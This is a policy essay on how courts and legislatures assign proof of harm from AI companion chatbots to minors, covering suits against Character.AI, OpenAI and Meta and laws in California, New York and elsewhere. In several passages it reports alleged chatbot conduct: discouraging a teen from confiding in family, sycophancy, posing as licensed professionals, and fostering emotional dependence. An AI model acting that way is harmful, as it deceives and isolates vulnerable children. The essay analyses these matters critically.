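If a companion causes depression at 15 in someone who would otherwise have developed it at 20, a study that counts cases at 21 finds no effect. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the share of excess cases as the probability of causation, because courts also count harms that a product only hastened. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, accordingly treats that share as a lower limit on the probability. A product may therefore still be the probable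 cause when *R* is below 2.

American courts disagree about how strictly to apply the rule. According to Green and colleagues, some require a ratio above 2 before a jury may hear the claim, while others accept a lower one if there is enough evidence about the plaintiff, such as a doctor's testimony ruling out other likely causes. Most courts don't require population studies.

Judges could also award partial damages instead of all or nothing. If the company paid each of the 130,000 claimants 23% of their loss, its total payment would match the harm it had caused. Courts have seldom gone this far. In 1980 California's highest court let women with DES injuries collect from drug makers according to each company's share of the market, but those women could show that DES had harmed them. They just didn't know whose pills their mothers had taken. Teenagers who use three chatbots would struggle to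 prove both that a chatbot harmed them and which company made it.

### Deaths that left a record

The first chatbot lawsuits were about deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She had to show that the companies had designed the app badly or failed to warn of its dangers, and that this had caused his death. Her main evidence was the record of his conversations with a chatbot he had become deeply attached to.

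Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" this at such an early stage. She let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and other judges need not follow her. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury weighed the evidence and no higher court considered the speech question.

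Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They too must prove a defective or careless design and a link to the death, and they also rely on chat logs. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's own software had flagged many of his messages as signs of danger. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that dozens of private suits against the company had followed by October 2026.

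OpenAI's defense shows that causation can be disputed even after a death. But jurors in such a case can read what the chatbot wrote in the person's last weeks and judge whether it made things worse. In a case of slow harm, they might read five years of friendly conversations, none of them alarming. The plaintiff would have to show that these conversations kept friendships from forming, with no record of the friendships that were lost.

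Money also affects which cases reach court. Injury lawyers in the United States usually pay the costs themselves and take a share of any winnings, and a case that needs experts on cause can be very expensive. A lawyer can justify that expense for a child's death, but few would take the case of a 19-year-old who is lonelier than they might have been, with a 23% chance that the companion is the reason. The clearest harms therefore reach court first, and the public may think they are the only ones.

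### A slow harm that reached a jury

One important case doesn't fit this pattern. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm that had built up since childhood in a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or 11 (reports differ). She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, couldn't concentrate at school, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

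The plaintiff's lawyers didn't have to prove that the apps were the only cause of her harm, or even the main one. In Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles' *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors had to decide whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. On the duty to warn, they had to decide whether Meta should have known that the design was likely to be dangerous to minors, whether users would have failed to realize the danger, and whether a reasonable company would have warned them. The jury answered yes to every question.

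Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that K.G.M.'s lawyers used her testimony, therapists, engineers and the companies' internal documents to argue that features such as endless feeds and constant notifications had hooked her. The defense pointed to signs in her medical records of abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. The companies also said that no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness.

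"Substantial factor" describes how large a part the product must have played in the harm, while "more likely than not" is how sure the jury must be that it did. A 23% chance that the product played such a part would not be enough, however "substantial factor" is worded. K.G.M.'s lawyers overcame this problem with detail about her life, which gave jurors reasons to think her case was unlike the average one. This is a sensible way to decide a single claim, but a moving account can persuade a jury whether or not the product was the cause, and the verdict is poor evidence about teenagers in general.

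Section 230 required the jurors to disregard what K.G.M. had seen on the apps, so her lawyers based their case on the apps' design instead (Huamani and Ortutay, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026).

The award was $6 million, half of it punitive, and Meta owes 70%. That is tiny for companies of this size, but K.G.M.'s was a test case. The Washington Times (2026) counted more than 1,600 plaintiffs in the same California proceeding and more than 2,300 cases in federal court. If all of them won as much, the awards would total around $23 billion. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The next month, 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that both companies had appealed.

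K.G.M. was six when she started and 20 when she won her case. A child who began confiding in a chatbot at 14 in 2023 would get a verdict in 2037 at the same pace.

### What states have to prove

States can avoid most of the difficulty of proving cause by suing for deception. Under a typical consumer protection law, a state must show that a company misled the public about its product, and a judge or jury can then impose a penalty without deciding which child was harmed.

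In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found the day before the K.G.M. verdict that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, where predators could reach children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August a judge also declared Meta a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct unreasonably harmed the community as a whole, and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Fair Observer's *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026)). In principle, a nuisance claim suits slow harm well, because a survey could show 30,000 extra cases of depression in a state even if nobody could identify which people they were.

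Pennsylvania's 2026 suit against Character.AI requires even less proof. The state accuses the company of offering chatbots that posed as licensed medical professionals. It must show that they did and that this breaks its licensing laws, but not that any patient was harmed. A saved conversation in which a chatbot claims to hold a license would be strong evidence.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, and misled consumers about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT has sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents. To win, the states must prove that OpenAI knew of or should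 have disclosed dangers that it played down, so internal documents will probably matter more than studies of loneliness. Some of the states' demands go well beyond children and would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models until someone shows that the models are aligned with human values. This would amount to a court-imposed requirement to prove safety.

OpenAI answered that it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for minors. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The figure is reassuring about most teenagers but is weak evidence about the heaviest users. If three in every 100 spent four hours a day, they would add only about seven minutes to the average.

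These suits could change how chatbots treat children without settling whether they cause slow harm. Meta's August settlement with the states was similar. The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) values the settlement of 48 states' claims at up to $18 billion, slightly more than PBS News reported. Meta agreed to a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, an end to push notifications during school hours, and an independent auditor who will assess whether the measures work. The auditor's findings could be more useful than the money. Spread over ten years, $18 billion is about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year, and the company's shares rose on the day.

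About $5.3 billion of that sum depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and together paying the same amount. Meta has an obvious interest in binding its competitors, but the condition also addresses a weakness of lawsuits, which change only the company being sued.

### Getting hold of the documents

Lawsuits are unusually good at making companies reveal what they knew. Once a case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand the other's records and question its staff under oath. Most of what the public knows about Meta's unpublished research on its users came from litigation. At the K.G.M. trial, according to Michigan Public, jurors saw a Meta document with the advice that, to "win big with teens," the company had to attract them as tweens. Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, though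 the minimum age was 13. Laura Marquez-Garrett, one of K.G.M.'s lawyers, said before the verdict that getting such documents into the public record made the case historic whatever the jury decided.

In companion cases, the most valuable records would be experiments in which a company varied a chatbot's warmth or memory and measured how long minors stayed. Regulators could use these in ways that no single plaintiff could. But judges often let companies keep documents confidential before trial, and a settlement can keep them confidential permanently. TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M. on undisclosed terms before her trial, and Garcia's case also ended before trial. Families have every right to settle, but other families may then have to uncover the same evidence again.

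### When the company is gone

Plaintiffs who win in court also need a defendant who can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and a court application the next day described Character.AI's "4-year lifespan as an active platform," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A user who was 14 when the service opened had only just reached adulthood by the time of the filing.

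The lawsuits were only part of the reason for Character.AI's bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), and the company also cited high development costs. It had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction starting from a $20 million bid by Disney (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the platform in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

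Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits against a company, though states can usually continue to enforce their laws. Existing claimants then share what is left with the other creditors. People who discover a harm years later are in a worse position, because the buyer in a bankruptcy sale generally doesn't take on the seller's old liabilities. If good studies showed in 2033 that Character.AI had damaged its early users' ability to make friends, the company that designed the product would probably have no money and might no longer legally exist.

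Courts have found a way to set money aside for future victims of asbestos, which can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and later set up a trust that covered people who had not yet fallen ill. But by then doctors knew which diseases asbestos caused and could estimate how many more people would get sick. Nobody could make such an estimate for AI companions, so a judge would have little basis for setting money aside.

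Evidence can disappear along with the money. The company says the accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. This protects what children wrote in confidence. Attorneys general from 42 states had objected to a sale of users' chats. But those conversations are also the best record of how children used a companion in its first four years. Unless a court or research body keeps a secure copy, researchers may later be unable to study whether the conversations harmed the children.

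A company that expects to be sold or bankrupt within ten years has little reason to fear a verdict in fifteen, though Meta, Google and OpenAI may well still exist and be able to pay. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companion companies to carry insurance that outlasts them, as some governments require of mines that will need cleaning up after they close. Insurers would then have a reason to ask about slow harm while the company was still selling its product.

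## Who must prove what under chatbot laws and proposals

Lawsuits push companies to be careful through the threat of damages, while legislatures can set rules before anyone is hurt. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. California and New York have gone furthest to protect minors. California makes companies assess the risks to children and hire auditors, while New York bans a list of features. Neither law requires anyone to show that years of use are safe or harmful.

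### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's AB 1064 came closest to a proof-of-safety rule. Under its final text, which AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces, a company could not offer a companion to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
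- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in sexually explicit conversation
- putting agreement with the child ahead of the facts or the child's safety
- maximizing engagement in a way that overrides these safeguards

CalMatters (2025) described this as requiring companies to show that their chatbots were safe, but the bill did not designate anyone to receive the evidence. Each company would have decided for itself whether its chatbot qualified, and the attorney general or an injured child could have sued if the company was wrong. The bill did not specify which side would bear the burden of proof in such a lawsuit, so a judge might have had to decide.

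The standard was also very hard to meet. If a chatbot encourages self-harm once in ten million messages, and a million teenagers each send it 20 messages a day, it will do so about twice a day. The company can foresee this, so its chatbot fails the standard. A limit on the rate of such replies would have been more workable. A company that ran 30 million realistic test messages without a bad reply could be about 95% sure that the true rate was below one in ten million. Software can run that test quickly, but no batch of test messages can show whether a child will have fewer friends in five years. This helps explain why lawmakers find it easier to write rules about acute harms.

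A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected that a general-purpose chatbot could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18 (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Weight-loss tips that help one teenager might encourage another's eating disorder, and the chatbot would know about the disorder only if the teenager mentioned it.

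The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 60 votes to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate, according to Plural's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. He wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor blamed heavy lobbying by technology companies. Lobbying may well have mattered, but Newsom's objection was a fair reading of the text.

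AB 1064 would also have done little about slow-acting harm. Its opening findings stated that companions increase dependency and distort children's social development, but most of its six prohibitions dealt with acute dangers. A truthful, affectionate chatbot could have complied even if a lonely child talked to it for four hours every night.

### Counting crisis referrals

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their companions from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Child safety groups supported the bill at first, but CalMatters reported that they turned against it after amendments they thought conceded too much to the industry.

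In his veto message, Newsom presented SB 243's reports as a way to understand how companions might affect mental health. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The reports "shall include only the information listed," so a company can't use them to report anything about loneliness or emotional reliance. Readers won't learn much about suicide risk from them either. If a company's referrals rise from 40,000 to 50,000, its users may be more distressed, or it may have more users or better detection software. Companies don't have to report their number of users, so readers can't calculate a referral rate from the reports.

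### Adam's Law

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is California's second attempt. The state Senate passed its version 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*, and Newsom signed the final bill on September 10, 2026. Business groups had opposed the bill unless it was amended, though the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called it an important step in the right direction.

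In its analysis of a parallel bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that nobody knows the full effects on children of turning to AI in place of people. Lawmakers acted despite this uncertainty, as the precautionary principle would allow.

The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that keeps minors out escapes most of the other duties, so some may exclude them, which Newsom wanted to avoid.

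From July 1, 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion. The enacted text, available in CalMatters' bill database, requires the assessment to include "a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm." The company must describe its methods, cite the research it consulted, and explain why if it relied only on public benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). But the law sets no minimum length for these evaluations, and it requires companies to involve children only when testing whether families can find the safety settings in the interface.

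The company must then take "measures that reasonably mitigate any child safety risk identified in the risk assessment," so a company that identifies no risk has nothing to mitigate. An earlier version would have required companies to ensure that a companion did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, which is much closer to a proof-of-safety rule. Lawmakers removed that duty before the final vote. They also dropped a requirement to assess how likely each harm was.

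### Whether "covered harm" includes slow harm

The risk assessment deals with "covered harm," which includes "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child." This wording does not exclude harm that takes years to appear, so serious depression that a companion gradually led a teenager into could count.

But each condition makes slow harm harder to include. "Severe" leaves out a small loss spread over many children, such as one fewer close friend each. No study has followed children from their first AI companion to adulthood, so a company could argue that a harm was not "reasonably foreseeable". Published warnings might defeat that argument, but a company would still be safer not running studies that might turn up bad news. The "reasonable child" may also be more resilient than the children most drawn to warm chatbots, though a court could read the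 phrase more generously.

The law's design rules address slow harm more directly, because they apply without anyone having to prove harm. By default, a child's companion must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and only a parent can change these settings. Users aged 16 and 17 can resume a saved conversation and have memory by default if the company adds safeguards. The default limits are one hour per session and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing 14 things to a child, including expressing romantic interest, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks and "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support."

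"Reasonable measures" is a less strict standard than AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable." A company would not break the law with one bad reply if it had made a sensible effort to prevent it. A prosecutor would have to show that the effort was inadequate, and could then seek up to $5,000 for each affected child, or $15,000 if the violation was intentional.

The time limits will mostly affect the heaviest users. A 14-year-old who talks to one companion for an hour every night until turning 18 will spend about 1,460 hours with it without ever reaching the daily limit. The limit also applies separately to each company, so a child can spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then move on to another company's.

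Children who suffer actual harm can sue a company that breaks the design rules, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress," which would probably exclude ordinary loneliness.

### Who sees the audits

Companies must have an outside auditor check their compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. Companions launched after January 1, 2029 need an audit before release. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the result. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A company the size of Character Technologies would probably have been exempt. A child who is 14 today will be 16 when the first audits are due and 19 when the exemption ends.

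The auditor mainly determines whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The report must describe any tests of whether the company's safeguards work. But the auditor doesn't have to measure how children are doing, so a company could pass every audit while its users became steadily lonelier.

Few people will see the full reports. The attorney general receives a summary written by the company and can request the full report only for cause. The company may black out trade secrets in that report, and the attorney general must keep it confidential. The public gets a "high-level summary" on the company's website, and the final bill gives researchers no access to the full reports. An earlier version would have sent every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual review from 2028.

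Confidentiality helps keep competitors and predators from exploiting weaknesses that the reports may describe. A secure archive for approved researchers would also have protected against this. As things stand, two companies could find the same warning sign in the same year without either learning of the other's finding.

### New York's twelve features

New York's simpler law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers nearly any chatbot that keeps up a conversation, with exceptions for narrow tools such as customer service bots. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. Companies must check users' ages or leave the features out for everyone.

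| What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Harm it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Slow |
| Claim a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the child | Slow |
| Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals | Slow |
| Flatter the child | Slow |
| Ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings | Slow |
| Use personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Slow |
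| Deceive minors about being a machine | Slow |
| Use other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general may specify | Slow |
| Promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Acute |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | Both |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety measures | Both |
| Produce sexually explicit material | Acute |

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and they don't have to prove that a feature harmed anyone. A saved conversation in which a chatbot told a 15-year-old that it missed them would be enough to prove a violation. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

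This frees the state from having to prove slow harm, but it doesn't shift the burden to companies, because they can't win back a feature by showing that it is safe. The legislature has decided the question itself, on uneven evidence. The British trial gives some support to the rules on emotional appeals but little to the rule on memory. Under the memory rule, if a child told a chatbot on Monday that their grandmother had died, the chatbot could not use this on Tuesday. That would hurt some children, though it might also lead some of them to talk to a person who does remember.

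Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, thinks the undefined categories make it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). A homework helper that tells a student it prefers the second draft might count as offering a personal opinion. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that the bill would in effect ban minors from useful tools. CCIA (2026) predicted that the bill would eliminate personalized tutoring and push minors toward foreign companions outside American jurisdiction, and wanted it to cover only children under 13.

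The attorney general could answer some of these objections with regulations that define flattery or opinion. But if companies challenge the law on free speech grounds, the state may have to produce evidence of harm after all, because many of the rules concern what a chatbot tells a child.

The January version of the bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves and they then did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot "caused or contributed to the injury" unless the company proved otherwise. This would have shifted the burden of proof on causation, which is often the hardest part of a case. Lawmakers removed both the right to sue and the presumption. The presumption applied only to self-harm, so it would not have helped anyone claiming slow harm.

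### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. Companies would have to check that their users were adults, but nobody would have to prove that companions harmed children. As introduced, the bill also gave companies no way to offer minors a safer companion.

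The KIDS Act, which passed the House in June 2026, combines several bills, including rules on crisis referrals and chatbots. According to ITIF, it also imposes a duty to design online services to prevent and mitigate harm to minors. ITIF objects that "harm" is too vague and would invite expensive lawsuits. A regulator could interpret the word to include growing loneliness but would then need evidence that a particular design had caused it.

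Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Companies now argue in almost every case that a chatbot is not a product, and the act would settle that question. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the product caused their injury.

The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, is less strict but would do more to produce evidence. It would set up family accounts with time limits for children under 13 and direct the National Science Foundation to study how chatbots affect children's social development. That study would address the main gap in the research, though its value would depend on its length and access to company data.

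Congress had enacted none of these bills by late October, when Levy described it as doing little to regulate AI. Any that are unfinished when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Rules abroad

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to explicitly covering slow harm. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The act's introduction specifies that this includes "harms that may be accumulated over time." A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, but it must show that harm is reasonably likely, and current studies of companions would barely support that. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices.

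European regulators have found privacy law easier to use. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million without having to show that the chatbot had made anyone lonelier. The company's violations included processing users' data without an adequate legal basis and having no effective age checks.

Australia's online safety regulator can enforce industry codes that have applied to AI chatbots since March 2026. The codes are meant to keep children away from sexual content and material that promotes self-harm. Like SB 243, they mostly address what a chatbot might tell a child in a single conversation.

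Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 focused more on dependence. Companies offering humanlike chatbots would have to assess how dependent users were and step in when they showed signs of addiction. Chatbots would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and minors would need a guardian's consent to use one for emotional companionship. Requiring companies to look for dependence is a good idea, and classifiers can already detect it fairly well. But companies would then monitor children's emotions closely, and the Chinese state might gain access to what they found.

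### Approval and recall, or parents and research

Bernstein wants companies to prove that a companion is safe before they launch it. They would have to show that it stays within its safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators could order recalls of companions already on sale. She argues that companies can't solve the problem alone, because one that builds a less addictive chatbot will lose users to its competitors. A rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage.

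Bernstein's most original proposal is that regulators could cover any software that in fact affects health, whatever its maker intends. American law now treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so companion companies can avoid that classification by not making medical claims.

This would stop companies from escaping regulation through careful marketing, but regulators would need evidence of a product's impact, whereas they can judge a company's intentions from its advertisements. If the rules covered a companion only after someone had shown that it affected health, critics would have to prove harm before companies had to prove safety. California's definition avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a chatbot is *capable* of sustaining a relationship, which anyone can check quickly.

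The three things Bernstein wants companies to show also differ greatly in difficulty. A company can test its safeguards before launch with millions of simulated messages, and can learn something about excessive use from a trial of a few months. It can't show before launch that a companion won't displace friendships over five years. Requiring that proof first would amount to a ban on companions, while accepting a four-week trial would mean approving them with almost no evidence about such long-term effects. Temporary approval would work better, with continued sales depending on a longer study. The approval would have to end if the company missed the study's deadline, to avoid the kind of delay that kept Makena on sale.

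ITIF takes nearly the opposite view. It would have parents mark a device as belonging to a child, so that apps could recognize underage users without collecting more data. Parents would get better controls, schools would teach children how AI works, and the industry would write its own safety standards. ITIF opposes bans for minors, time limits and rules against flattery, but it supports crisis protocols and wants Congress to fund research. It warns that lawmakers who act too hastily may destroy benefits they don't yet understand.

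For slow harm, this is a proof-of-harm rule, though better than Kehoe's because public money would pay for some of the evidence. Its weakness is that the evidence would not automatically trigger a restriction. Lawmakers would only then start drafting one, and by that time companions would be harder to withdraw. Bernstein also notes that companies have little incentive to enforce parental controls and that children routinely get around them.

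Despite their different conclusions, both sides want safeguards against self-harm and would accept a system for telling apps that a user is a child. A separate California law already sets up a similar system, in which operating systems will collect a user's age at account setup and pass it to app developers, according to Eichen and Leong.

ITIF also praises a Utah law that compares the risk of using mental health chatbots with the risk of seeing a licensed therapist. Such comparisons are useful because they specify what counts as safe enough. They are harder to make for AI companions because the alternative to using one differs from one teenager to the next.

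### The rules side by side

| Law or proposal | Who must show what | Standard | Harms covered | Who checks | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, California (vetoed) | Company (probably): its chatbot can't do six things | "Not foreseeably capable" | Mostly acute | Courts, after a lawsuit | None |
| SB 243, California | Company: it has a crisis protocol | Having and publishing one | Suicide and self-harm | State suicide prevention office gets yearly counts | None |
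| Adam's Law, California | Company: it assessed risks and followed the design rules | Reasonable measures | Severe harm, plus some causes of reliance | Auditor the company hires | None, but audits every two years |
| New York | State: a banned feature reached a minor | Ordinary civil standard | Acute harm and simulated relationships | Attorney general | None |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Company: its users are adults | Age check | Any harm from companions | Government enforcers | None as introduced |
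| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Whoever sues: the product caused the injury | More likely than not | Individual injuries | Courts | None as introduced |
| EU AI Act | Regulator: the system exploits a vulnerability and harm is likely | "Reasonably likely" | Significant harm, including accumulated harm | National authorities | Yearly, for the list of bans |
| Bernstein's proposal | Company: the companion is safe before launch | Left to the regulator | Acute and slow | Regulator, before and after launch | Continuous monitoring |
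| ITIF's proposal | Critics: slow harm exists | Not specified | Mostly acute | Parents and industry | None |

The KIDS Act is missing because it combines too many different rules to fit in one row.

None of the American laws sets a date for deciding whether its rules on children were right. New York's ban on memory will stay in force even if good studies find memory harmless, and California's two-hour limit will stay the same even if studies find that one hour does damage. The interim ban on phthalates in toys did have a panel and a deadline, though the commission missed the deadline.

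### Whether 1925 is repeating itself

In the 1920s, workers' deaths led to safer factories but no limits on exhaust. Chatbot laws also began with deaths. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's bill, cited Adam Raine before the chamber passed it unanimously. In *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026), Hochul justifies the law by pointing to "too many tragic incidents."

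SB 243 closely fits the pattern of 1925, as do the laws in Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and several other states that ITIF lists as requiring crisis referrals. These laws reasonably address the danger that has produced victims and lawsuits, since the evidence for it is strongest. But a state could carry them all out perfectly and still know nothing about children who talk to a chatbot every night and never mention suicide.

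The newer laws in New York and California depart from the pattern by restricting chatbot features before anyone has proved that those features do harm. Eight of the twelve features that New York restricts concern a chatbot's imitation of a relationship, and California's limits on memory, notifications and time address everyday use.

Lawmakers have not arranged to measure slow-acting harm. Adam's Law requires companies to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years, but not a sample of ordinary ones. New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints, and California's must set up a similar system by 2028. Complaints work well for acute harm, but people being harmed slowly seldom know they have anything to report. A parent may complain that a chatbot discussed suicide with their son, but is unlikely to complain that he has one friend instead of three.

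The two laws could still produce good evidence, because they start on different dates and most states have nothing like them. Researchers could survey teenagers in New York and in a state without such a law, then survey the same teenagers again in 2028 and compare the changes in loneliness. Statewide averages would be nearly useless for this, though. If daily confiding raised loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, but only 4% of children did it, the average for all children would rise by just 0.008 standard deviations. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, researchers would need about 245,000 children in each state to detect that, even if New York's law removed the whole effect.

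Following the heaviest users would be far cheaper. Researchers would need about 390 of them in each state to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and could find them by surveying about 9,750 children. Some of these heavy users would drop out or switch to chatbots that ignore the law, so the study would need to be larger. Researchers would also need to ask their first questions before January 1, 2027, when the law changes what New York's chatbots do.
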